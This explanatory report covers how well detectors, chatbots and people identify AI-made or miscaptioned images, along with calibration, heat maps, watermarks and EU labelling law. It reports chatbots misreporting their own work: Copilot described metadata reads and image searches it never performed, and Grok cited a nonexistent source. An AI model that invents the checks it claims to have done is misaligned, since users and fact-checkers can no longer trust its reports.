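Errors in CONVEX's labels make GPT-5-mini look slightly worse than it is. In the hand check, 9% of the labels for AI-generated images and 8% of those for miscaptioned images were wrong. If every wrongly labelled picture belonged in the other group, GPT-5-mini would actually flag about 59% of AI-generated images and 11% of miscaptioned ones, but still only about 22% of its flags would be right.

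The best system of October 2026 does much better on the same sum.

| Share of pictures that are AI-made | Flags that are right, GPT-5-mini (CONVEX rates) | Flags that are right, Gemini-3.8-Flash (WildAIGC-Bench rates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 28% |
| 5% | 16% | 67% |
| 25% | 55% | 93% |
| 50% | 79% | 97% |

The 67% is uncertain because Gemini-3.8-Flash wrongly flagged only ten photographs. If the real photographs tested were a random sample, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.9%, and the share of its flags that are correct anywhere from 81% down to 52%.

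The choice of genuine pictures matters even more. Using the same rule for raising a flag in both tests, B-Free wrongly flagged 3.1% of the photographs in WildAIGC-Bench but 27.8% of the genuine pictures in CONVEX. Photographs on news sites are usually clean and complete, while miscaptioned pictures on X often carry added text and many have been compressed several times. If Gemini-3.8-Flash's false positive rate rose in the same proportion on X, it would reach about 14%, and only about 18% of its flags would be right. Nobody has published that test, so the share of correct flags on ordinary posts may lie anywhere between 18% and 67%.

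The 25% row is closer to the work of Full Fact, where AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of all checks. The same detector can therefore be useful to a fact-checker but harmful if it automatically labels every post. *Déjà VAE* warns that a false accusation can hurt a real person, such as a photographer whose genuine picture is labelled "fake".

All of these calculations count AI-made pictures, whether or not anyone is using them to deceive. Flagging an openly labelled AI illustration would count as correct, even though nothing about the post is false.

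### Does a detector's verdict help to judge the claim?

The genuine pictures in the CONVEX test all came from posts that note-writers reported as misleading. A perfect synthetic-image detector would score 100% on the test and still classify as genuine 10,866 pictures with allegedly false captions.

Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, tested how much such a detector helps in judging whether a post is true. They used two collections of picture-text pairs, MMFakeBench and DGM4. Most false items in MMFakeBench have a false text or a text that doesn't match the picture, and only a minority have a picture with detectable manipulation. DGM4 has more altered pictures, including swapped faces and edited facial features, often in a small part of the image.

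The team compared three approaches. In the first, five detectors judged only the picture. The second was a fact-checking system that gathered evidence about the text and the picture, using tools such as web search, image analysis, and a way to identify names and dates. Two language models then argued over the evidence, one against the claim and the other for it, and another model gave the verdict. The third was a hybrid, which gave the same system a detector's verdict on the picture, and how confident the detector was, as additional evidence.

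| Approach | F1 on MMFakeBench | F1 on DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors, picture only | 0.25 to 0.53 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Evidence search with a detector's verdict added | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Evidence search alone | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The detectors' weak scores are unsurprising, since a detector that correctly accepts a genuine picture is marked wrong whenever the caption is false. The more useful finding is that the detector's verdict made the evidence search worse. In one example from DGM4, someone had used software that leaves few traces to swap a face in a news photograph. The detector answered "real" with high confidence, and the system stopped examining the picture early. It then found sources that supported the text, both debating models cited the detector, and the final verdict was "real".

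The system gave the detector more weight than its accuracy justified. If 5% of pictures are AI-made, a picture that the detector accepts still has a 2.7% chance of being AI-made, given GPT-5-mini's rates. A fact-checker should therefore change their opinion of the picture only slightly when the detector accepts it. The result also doesn't show whether the caption gives the right date or place.

Sagar and colleagues recommend using detector verdicts only as an optional hint. Their experiment doesn't rule out a larger role, because the five detectors date from 2020 to 2024 and the team tried only one way of adding a verdict. In one of their examples, a confident "fake" verdict on a plainly synthetic picture helped the hybrid reach the right answer. A system that ignored "real" verdicts and followed up only the "fake" ones might gain something, but they did not test that. The evidence search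 also did poorly on DGM4, where it was only 55% accurate and random guessing would give 50%.

### When only the pixels are left

A newly generated picture has no earlier copies for an evidence search to find. Of the 100 imaginary posts about the Aldmere flood, 55 had pictures with no earlier copy online, and 15 of those posts were false. If the 15 false posts had AI-made pictures, a search could not tell them from the 40 genuine photographs, but a detector with Gemini-3.8-Flash's rates would flag about nine of the 15 and probably none or one of the 40. Removing the flagged posts would reduce the share of false posts from 27% to about 13%.

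In September 2026, Lead Stories examined a picture that seemed to show Donald Trump, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and others raising their glasses at a black-tie event. Searches for the picture turned up nothing credible, so Lead Stories relied on online detection tools to conclude that AI had generated it.

Different kinds of system also miss different pictures. In one CONVEX example, all three synthetic-image detectors accepted an AI picture of the Pope with a rainbow flag as real, while the vision-language models rejected it. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that the pixels were clean but the scene was implausible. The results were reversed for a picture that supposedly showed Joe Biden. The detectors flagged it, perhaps because of subtle traces, while the vision-language models accepted the ordinary-looking scene.

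In WildAIGC-Bench, all ten synthetic-image detectors missed the same 94 of the 600 fakes, and Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 45 of those. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini-3.8-Flash missed. A checker who flagged a picture whenever either Gemini-3.8-Flash or B-Free did would catch 439 of the 600 fakes, or 73%, compared with 60% for Gemini-3.8-Flash alone.

The pair would also raise more false alarms. B-Free wrongly flagged 20 photographs and Gemini-3.8-Flash ten, so together they would wrongly flag between 20 and 30 of the 638, depending on how much the two lists overlap. If 5% of the images checked were fake, between 45% and 55% of the pair's flags would be right, down from 67%. Catching more fakes may justify this for a fact-checker who looks into every flag, but probably not for an automatic label. Yu and colleagues tried all 80 combinations of a synthetic-image detector with a general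 model, and balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of them.

### Forged documents and screenshots

A fake notice or screenshot may contain no people, shadows or scenery, which leaves a detector with less to examine. Recent generators can also write long passages of correct text in a convincing layout. For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 to make 600 such pictures in Chinese and English, 100 of each of six kinds: news layouts, official notices, app and web pages, certificates and receipts, charts and dashboards, and exam or school documents. The false claim is written in the picture, as in a notice that an exam has moved to another date.

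They also imitated the ways documents are shared. Some of the pictures look like clean screenshots, and others like scans, faxes, phone photographs of a screen or compressed reposts. For comparison, the team collected 450 real images of the same kinds.

On average, fifteen vision-language models caught 31.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.1% of the real images, but results varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-11B-V flagged 86.3% of the fakes but also 79.6% of the real images. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the real images but caught just 11.5% of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the fifteen, catching 69.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 4.0% of the real images.

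To compare systems fairly, Yang and colleagues measured how many fakes each one caught when it wrongly flagged no more than 5% of real images. They raised the confidence a model had to report before its flag counted, until the model met that limit. The average share of fakes caught across the fifteen models then dropped to 10.5%. Several models fell to zero because they were about as confident on real images as on fakes. Yang and colleagues never lowered the confidence threshold, so cautious models such as GPT-5.4 kept their original scores and might have caught more fakes with a lower one.

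Three commercial detection services caught an average of 57.6% of the fakes under the same limit. The best, Hive AI, caught 75.2% and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the real images. If 5% of the images were fake, about 81% of those it flagged would be fake. Three free detectors caught an average of less than 3% of the fakes.

| Who judged | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hive AI | 75.2% | 0.9% |
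| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Five students, majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| One student at a time | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Fifteen vision-language models, average | 31.2% | 17.1% |

Only 20 students, all at university, judged a balanced sample of 200 of the images, so the result may not hold for the wider public.

When the models missed a fake, their explanations mostly cited features that a forger would copy on purpose. Two-thirds mentioned the structured layout or template, and 61% mentioned the conventions of a screenshot or an app. Among the commercial models, detection was 11 points lower for fakes that looked like a photograph of a screen than for clean ones, and 10 points lower for cropped views. Blur and missing edges look like the natural result of someone passing a picture on, so any flaw can seem innocent. Detection was 9 points higher for fakes that looked like faxes.

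All of the fakes came from GPT Image 2, because Yang and colleagues found no other generator that could produce them reliably at the time. The figures may therefore not hold for fakes from other generators. The test also covers only whether AI made an image, and a real receipt can be used to support a false claim.

Results were similar for AI-made images of court evidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 members of the public judged such images, and those from two leading generators fooled them about half of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Three of the four leading vision-language models in the study detected 5% or fewer of the same images. The study attributes this to a high threshold for calling an image synthetic rather than to poor perception, possibly because training discouraged the models from labelling real images as synthetic.

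### Asking a chatbot "is this real?"

Most people who doubt a picture have no access to a commercial detector, but they can ask a chatbot. On X, users tag Grok under a post and get a public answer, which some Community Notes cite as proof.

In August 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of seven chatbots on ten genuine news photographs, described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). Only 14 of 280 answers correctly named the place, the date and the photographer. Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in any reputable outlet.

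The chatbots usually searched for a written description of the picture instead of the picture itself. One mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because its description, "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen", fits both. Another, Grok, identified floods in Valencia as floods in Venice because someone in the photograph wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

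Some answers described checks that never happened. Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, claimed to have read a photograph's metadata, run three reverse image searches and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The photograph showed an earthquake in Myanmar, and the file had no metadata.

Detectors seem to mistake real press photographs for fakes less often than they used to. In 2026, the general models in WildAIGC-Bench, the kind that chatbots run on, wrongly flagged 5.6% of such photographs on average. Accepting fakes as real is the more persistent problem.

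In one of the clearest cases, a chatbot failed to detect a fake picture that it had generated itself. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported in November 2025 that Filipinos had asked the chatbot about a viral picture of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. The news agency AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, the image generator in Google's Gemini. It had drawn more than a million views, and he added an "AI generated" label only after seeing how many people had shared it.

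Videos were even harder. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested chatbots on them in *AI Fools Itself* for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They used Sora to make 20 videos of false claims and removed the visible watermark with a free tool. They then uploaded each video to three chatbots and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot.

| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with the watermark |
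|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

A refusal to answer counted as a failure, so these figures slightly overstate how often a chatbot identified a fake as real. But the chatbots rarely disclosed that they could not detect AI content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. Grok attributed a watermarked video about fighter jets to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated".

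Gemini did much better on pictures from Google's own generator. Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible mark from five of these pictures, and Gemini recognised all five. The Gemini app can detect the invisible SynthID watermark in such pictures, so it does not have to rely on their appearance. At the time, this check was available only for content made with Google's AI.

Later in 2026, Full Fact published a longer record. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once shortly before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In five months they logged 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Going by the descriptions in Full Fact's list, 27 of those 33 involved a picture or video. In 14 of the 27, at least one chatbot accepted an AI-made or edited item as real, such as a supposed view through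 the broken window of a Ryanair plane. In another 11, a chatbot misidentified a genuine picture or video of a real event. In the remaining two, ChatGPT mistook a video game clip and a scene from a television series for real footage.

Models could make different mistakes about the same clip. When shown a building on fire in the centre of Glasgow, Grok took it for Tel Aviv under Iranian missile fire, ChatGPT placed it on a named street in Tel Aviv in October 2024, and one Gemini model also called it old footage from that month. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated the answer after Full Fact had published the correction.

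Many answers improved once the fact-check was online, and some cited it. Every chatbot that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed its answer. So a chatbot may be fairly reliable on a rumour after a fact-check is published but unreliable a day earlier, when most people are seeing it.

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so we cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app, and linked to social media posts instead of supplying the picture or video. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them again. Both companies' objections are reasonable, but a company that retests after publication does so with the fact-checks already online.

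Chatbots can also disagree with one another about a picture. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot said it did not have enough evidence to judge.

Chatbots do better when the claim comes in words. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. A question in words already contains the names and events to search for. With a picture, the chatbot first has to work out what the picture shows, and many of the answers in the Tow Center's and Full Fact's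 tests went wrong at that step.

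## Can a detector explain its verdict truthfully?

When Microsoft's Copilot wrongly named the photographer of a news picture, it supported its answer by citing metadata it had not read and image searches it had not run. Those reasons were plausible, because a fact-checker might have given them, but they were not faithful, meaning they did not state what led the system to its answer.

A detector's reason can also be true but unfaithful, meaning that it did not produce the verdict. Suppose a detector flags an AI-made picture of a flood because of a faint pixel pattern, but reports that a man in the water has six fingers on one hand. The reason is unfaithful even if he does have six, which a reader can check. If he has five, it is also false. *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a description of a flaw that is not in the picture a "forensic hallucination".

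A faithful explanation helps readers judge how far to trust a verdict. Some detectors learn to associate fakes with a file format because most of the fakes in their training data had that format. Readers told that an image was flagged for its file format would know to ignore the verdict, but a convincing remark about misshapen fingers would hide the problem when the fingers played no part in the verdict.

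Researchers test whether a detector's stated reason is faithful by changing the supposed cause and running the detector again. Suppose a detector labels a photo fake and gives a man's sixth finger as the reason. If it is just as confident after someone edits the hand to have five fingers, the sixth finger did not cause the verdict.

### Probabilities

Many detectors report a probability, such as "90% likely to be fake". A conventional detector reaches its verdict by comparing this number with a threshold, so the number does reflect the decision, but it gives no reason for it. Its usefulness depends on calibration. A detector is calibrated if 90% of the pictures it scores at 90% are fake, and the same holds for every other score t:

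P(fake | score = t) = t

Researchers measure how far a detector departs from this with the expected calibration error. They sort the pictures by score, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average score with the share of fakes in it:

error = Σ (group's share of all pictures) × |average score − share of fakes|

Suppose a detector gives half the pictures an average score of 90%, but only 70% of them are fake. It gives the other half an average score of 20%, and 20% of them are fake. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

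*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, June 2026) measured this error for three detectors trained on face swaps. For one of them, Biswas corrected the scores using six familiar kinds of face swap, then applied the same correction to pictures from 21 generators. The error averaged 0.033 for generators whose pictures the detector recognised well (an AUC above 0.85). It averaged 0.451, or about 45 percentage points, for those where the detector did little better than guessing, or worse (an AUC below 0.60).

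About 100 labelled pictures from a new generator were enough to recalibrate the scores, though fact-checkers will rarely have them when the generator's pictures first appear in rumours. Recalibrated scores can also be useless. About 83% of the test pictures were fake, so a detector that gave every picture a score of 83% would be almost perfectly calibrated but could not tell fake pictures from real ones.

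The base rate matters for scores as well as for flags. If 83% of pictures are fake, the odds of a fake are 4.9 to 1 before the detector is used. A calibrated score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which is only 1.84 times as high. If 5% of pictures are fake, the same proportional increase in the odds gives a probability of only about 9%, provided the pictures are otherwise similar.

Biswas also looked for a warning sign that needs no labels. The detector's scores tended to move towards 50% on pictures from an unfamiliar generator. The size of this shift almost perfectly separated the 14 generators with a calibration error above 0.1 from the other seven. For one of the other two detectors, the link between such scores and how well the detector performed was much weaker. The method also needs a batch of pictures, so it can't show whether to trust a single score.

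The study covers only faces. Biswas first reported that labelled examples did not repair the scores, but later traced that result to an error in how the calculation handled tied scores. The finding about unfamiliar generators still held after the correction. A reader can't check a probability against one picture, because the picture is either fake or not. The only useful check is the detector's published record on many recent pictures.

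### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the verdict, according to some measure. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the last layer in the detector's neural network where position is still preserved. That layer produces many small grids of numbers, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much a small increase in its values would raise the "fake" score, then adds the grids together. Other heat maps show the model's attention weights.

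Both kinds of map can show where a detector found something but not what it found. In the picture of the elderly couple in Paris, a red patch on the woman's left hand could mean that the fingers are distorted, that the skin is too smooth, or that the detector gives extra weight to hands in every picture. Bagaria makes the same objection but does not measure how often heat maps mislead people.

A Grad-CAM heat map can also highlight parts of a picture that had little effect on the detector's verdict. Biswas divided pictures into 64 squares, removed one square at a time and recorded how much the "fake" score changed. A faithful map would give its strongest colours to the squares that changed the score most. Across 20 generators, the maps were more faithful where the detector performed better, with a correlation of 0.94. On the generators that the detector handled worst, the colours had almost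 no relation to how much each square changed the score. Heat maps are therefore least reliable on pictures from unfamiliar generators, where the verdict also needs the most scrutiny.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on EviDet, their own detector. They used several methods to choose the most important patches of each picture, then measured how far the "fake" probability fell when they kept only those patches or removed them. If a method is faithful, the probability should fall only a little when the chosen patches are kept and a lot when they are removed.

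| How the patches were chosen | Fall when only those patches remain | Fall when those patches are removed |
|---|---|---|
| EviDet's own evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |
| Attention | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| At random | 0.062 | 0.054 |

Removing the patches Grad-CAM highlighted had a fairly small effect, and keeping only those patches hurt performance more than keeping random ones. The attention map did much better. The test favours EviDet's map because training forced this detector to rely on the patches in that map. Grad-CAM might do better on an ordinary detector.

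A reader can examine the coloured area for something odd, but can't verify that this area decided the verdict without access to the detector.

### Written accounts of flaws

A vision-language model can give its reasons in sentences, which a reader can compare with the picture. To do this well, it needs many examples of good explanations, which people are slow to write. For AIGI-Holmes, Zhou and colleagues therefore had four open vision-language models explain the verdicts on 65,000 pictures and score one another's explanations. They then trained their own model to imitate the best ones.

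They then trained it further on pairs of explanations, so that it learned to favour the better one in each pair. To get the worse explanations, they prompted the same four models to argue for the wrong verdict. For another 2,000 pictures, people suggested corrections to the model's answers, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers accordingly.

This training rewards explanations that resemble good ones, but it doesn't check whether the stated flaws produced the verdict. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model trained only by imitation may copy templates without understanding the flaws, which is why they added the second stage. Their system also combines the language model's prediction with that of a network that detects pixel patterns, so the final verdict can depend on a pattern missing from the written explanation.

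Another problem is that many tests instruct the model to give its verdict before its reasons. A language model writes one word at a time, and each new word depends on the earlier ones. If the model has already called a picture fake, the explanation that follows can't have caused that verdict and is itself influenced by it. Some models reason at length before they answer, but the explanation they show may still differ from that reasoning.

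A model is more likely to invent details when it writes a long answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the picture's influence on each new word weakens as the text grows, and the model falls back on common phrases. A typical one is "inconsistent lighting", which appears in many explanations of fake pictures and is hard for readers to disprove.

Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TriDF*, measured how often models describe flaws that are not there. They built about 5,000 pairs of a genuine item and a deepfake, covering images, video and audio, and people recorded which flaws each deepfake contained. The team then told the models that an item was fake and asked them to list its flaws. Another language model matched each answer to a fixed list of flaw types, which allowed two calculations:

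invented share = 1 − (described flaws that are present ÷ all described flaws)

coverage = described flaws that are present ÷ all flaws present

If people found four flaws and a model describes five, two of which match, the model's invented share is 60% and its coverage is 50%. The table shows the results for images, averaged over all answers.

| Model | Coverage | Invented share | Answers with at least one invented flaw |
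|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 65% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 54% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 62% | 99.5% |

More than half of the flaws these models described were not ones the annotators had found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the most real flaws, but its answers were about twice as long as other models' and included many invented flaws. The models may have noticed some real flaws that the annotators missed, so the true shares of invented flaws are probably a little lower. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

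The models were poor at detecting flaws. On yes-or-no questions about whether a deepfake had a particular flaw, or where it was, GPT-5 had the best average score, 60.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models generally did better on blocky or banded areas than on wrong anatomy or objects that did not fit the scene, although wrong anatomy is the easiest flaw for a reader to check.

TriDF tests whether the flaws a model describes exist, but not whether they led to its verdict. A model could describe only real flaws and still have based its verdict on something else.

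### Tying the words to the evidence

Zhang and colleagues designed EviDet to make the explanation depend on the same evidence as the verdict. The system divides a picture into 1,024 patches and gives each patch i an evidence score eᵢ between 0 and 1. It estimates these scores partly by shrinking the picture, enlarging it again and measuring how the fine detail changes. The classifier then uses a weighted average of the features f of all the patches:

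F = Σᵢ (1 + eᵢ)fᵢ ÷ Σᵢ (1 + eᵢ)

A patch with a score of 1 counts twice as much as a patch with a score of 0. During training, the system repeatedly hides patches. It learns to keep calling a fake picture fake when only the high-scoring patches remain, and to become less sure when those patches are hidden. The large fall of 0.788 in the earlier test shows that this training worked, at least on pictures like those in its training data.

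A language model then writes the explanation from the patch features, the verdict and the map of evidence scores. At each step, the system calculates the probability of every candidate word v twice, once with the real map and once with a map of zeros. It prefers words that the real map makes more likely:

s(v) = log p(v, real map) + α × [log p(v, real map) − log p(v, zero map)]

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.30 with either the real evidence map or a map of zeros, while "jersey" has a probability of 0.20 with the real map and 0.05 with zeros. "Lighting" scores log 0.30, and "jersey" scores log 0.20 + log 4, which equals log 0.80. The system chooses "jersey", although "lighting" was more likely, because the real map raises only the probability of "jersey".

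On TriDF's images, this method of choosing words reduced the average share of invented flaws from 73% to 54% and raised coverage from 25% to 38.5%. The share of answers with at least one invented flaw fell from 93% to 84%. The system had to judge each picture before explaining it, and every fake it accepted as real counted as 100% invented, so part of the remaining 54% comes from missed fakes. Both versions used the same detector, so the improvement came from the choice of words.

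Zhang and colleagues compared EviDet only with open models and other forensic systems. Jiang-Lin and colleagues had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general commercial model from 2025, on the same task. It did about as well as EviDet, with an invented share of 56% and coverage of 42%.

The explanations point to the parts of the image that influenced the verdict, but may give the wrong reasons for it. The detector may have flagged a football player's outline because the fine detail there changed oddly when the system resized the picture. Readers can't see that change, so the language model writes about something visible, such as the outline looking unnatural. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the patches influenced the verdict, but not whether the sentences correctly described what the detector found in them. They also ran the patch test only on SID-Set, where the detector was 99.4% accurate. It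 was 70.5% accurate on TriDF, and Biswas's results suggest that its map might be less faithful there.

### Who judges the explanations?

Developers need to compare thousands of explanations, so they often use another vision-language model as the judge. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, tested how well such judges agree with people. Seven models gave a verdict on each of 500 real photographs and 500 pictures from ten generators, and explained why. People compared about 3,000 pairs of these answers, choosing the better one, a tie, or "both bad". The same seven models then judged the same pairs.

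On pairs with a clear winner, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 88.76%, and two people agreed with each other 98.30% of the time. When all four choices counted, the best model matched the human labels 69% of the time, and the two people agreed on 68% of a sample of 100 pairs. On the full task, the best automatic judge therefore agreed with the human labels about as often as another person did.

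The 88.76% figure also seems to leave out some pairs, probably those where Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no winner. People chose a winner in about 2,600 pairs, and 88.76% of those would be about 2,300 matches. But the model matched people on only about 68% of all the pairs, or roughly 2,050.

Neither the people nor the judges could see how the detectors had worked, so the benchmark measures which explanation people prefer, not which is faithful. GPT-4o was the most accurate detector, at 92%, but its explanations won only 33% of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 79% accurate and missed about 42% of the fakes, but its explanations won 94% of their comparisons. Its answers were usually longer and more detailed.

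A model can also correctly identify a flaw but draw the wrong conclusion from it. One answer pointed out that the text on a "no parking" sign was gibberish, but concluded that the photograph was real and someone had edited the sign. A reader could check the observation and reject the conclusion, which is a good reason to show readers the flaw as well as the verdict.

### An earlier copy of the picture

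A link to an earlier copy is often the easiest explanation for a reader to check. If a system reports that the video of looting "in France" was already online in 2023, a reader can open the page, compare the footage and see the date without understanding neural networks or trusting the system that found the link.

A link to an older copy of a picture truthfully explains the verdict if the system follows a fixed rule, such as rejecting a caption whenever a dated copy is older than the claimed event. The same fact then produces both the verdict and the explanation. A chatbot may instead decide from the picture's appearance and then add a link that seems to fit, or describe a search that never took place, as Copilot did. Readers can still test the claim by following the link, even if the chatbot misdescribes how it reached its verdict.

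An original photograph can expose an edit in the same way. Readers learn more from seeing the Singapore Airlines aeroplane before and after someone changed its lettering than from a heat map over the letters. There may be no original to show for a newly generated picture.

### Watermarks and signed origin records

A picture can also carry evidence of its own provenance. C2PA is an open standard for signed origin records, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or program that supports the standard works in three steps:

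1. **Hash the picture.** It calculates a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the picture data.
2. **Write the record.** It stores the hash with details such as the tool used, the time and any edits.
3. **Sign the record.** It signs the record with a secret key, and a matching public key allows others to verify the signature.

To check a picture, software recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If both checks pass, the reader knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the picture since. The signature does not prove that the scene was real, because someone could photograph a screen showing an AI-made picture and get a valid record from the camera.

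SynthID, the watermark that helped expose the Paris picture, is embedded in the image's pixels. Google DeepMind designed it to survive ordinary cropping and compression, but heavier changes can destroy it. A C2PA record is attached to the image file and is easier to lose, because a screenshot drops it and some platforms remove it from uploads.

A tool that checks for either kind of mark can report its reason truthfully. If it says "SynthID found", it reached its verdict by finding SynthID. But the mark shows only that a certain tool was used. It can mean "edited", so a news photograph sharpened with an AI tool may test positive although its scene is real. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine picture could even run it through an AI editor to add the mark.

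A missing mark is much weaker evidence. Many generators add none, people can remove marks, and most genuine photographs have never had an origin record. Suppose a fact-checker thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or AI-made, and that 60% of AI-made pictures carry a mark that the available tools can read. Of 200 such pictures, 100 are AI-made, and 40 of those show no mark, nor do the 100 genuine ones. If the tools find nothing, the chance that the picture is AI-made is 40 in 140, or about 29%.

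Neither kind of mark covers the caption added in a post. A SynthID detector would correctly find no watermark in the old photograph of the Brackwell flood that someone had passed off as Aldmere. A C2PA record could help if it included the date or place, because a reader could compare that with the caption. However, most old photographs have no such record, and people who reuse photographs to mislead have good reason to remove it.

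### The marking duties in EU law

The EU now requires some of these marks under Article 50 of its AI Act, which obliges companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a format that software can read. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Both dates have passed, so the duty now applies to old and new systems.

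People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose it. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the extra four months did not apply to them, so they have had to label deepfakes since 2 August. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the maximum fine for breaking the Article 50 rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and content published before the rules applied needs no label.

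The trade publication Net Influencer reports that tools that only assist with editing don't have to mark their output, and that satire, fiction and art have a lighter disclosure duty. A code of practice describes how to comply, but signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

A mark that only software can read informs the person looking at a picture only if they run a detector. Anyone with the Gemini app can check a picture for SynthID, Google's mark, so Ball (2026) overstates the problem for that mark in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* by arguing that most people can't reach the detectors they would need. But a reader has to suspect the picture first and choose the right tool, and a negative result from one company's tool doesn't rule out another company's generator.

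The labelling duty in Article 50 falls on whoever uses AI to make a deepfake, not on people who later share it, such as those who reposted the picture of the elderly couple without its label. Article 50 doesn't cover a genuine photograph with a false caption that a person wrote, because nobody used AI to make either.

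## Do explanations and labels help readers judge a picture?

The EU's labelling rules rest on the idea that people judge a picture better once they know that AI made it. Researchers have tested this idea in several experiments, as well as the effects of fact-check notices and short lessons in spotting fakes. Knowing how well readers judge pictures without help makes it easier to see what each of these adds.

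### How much a picture adds to a false claim

Hameleers, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *A Picture Paints a Thousand Lies?*, showed 1,404 Americans false social media posts, some as text alone and others with a picture. Participants found the posts with a picture slightly more credible. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, whether a post seemed to come from CNN or an ordinary citizen made little difference, but fact-checks worked as corrections.

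How much the format of a false story affects its credibility depends on the subject. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, tested 982 Americans with false text, AI-generated pictures and genuine videos taken out of context. For false stories about flight MH370, the airliner that vanished in 2014, participants found all three about equally credible. For false stories about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they found the videos more credible than the text or the pictures.

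Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, looked at which pictures persuade people most. They showed 212 American participants 20 AI-generated pictures with false headlines they had written to match, and 20 news photographs with true headlines. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each picture was, how much evidence it gave for the headline and, later, how far they believed the headline. Each extra point for realism went with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point for evidence with 0.29 more. The picture of the elderly couple in Paris had both qualities, since it looked like a press photograph and seemed to show the victims.

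These correlations don't prove that realism caused the belief. Someone who already finds a story plausible may also think its picture looks real. The experiment had no group that read the headlines without pictures, so it can't show how much the pictures added to belief.

### Telling AI-made pictures from photographs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that people often recognise deepfakes no better than chance. Other recent measurements of accuracy are much higher. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people sorted portraits into real photographs and AI-made ones, and their average score was 85.2%.

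In that experiment, accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, so a person of 60 would score about 24 points lower than a person of 20. On computers the same gap was about 9 points. Accuracy also varied by generator. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses human answers about portraits from the same two generators and gives an accuracy of 80.4% for ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% for those of Google's Imagen 3.

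Much of the disagreement with the older, more pessimistic studies probably comes from the generators they used. Most of those studies tested faces from StyleGAN2, which untrained people found hardest to judge in Guo and colleagues' comparison of five face generators. On faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, people scored 88% to 89%.

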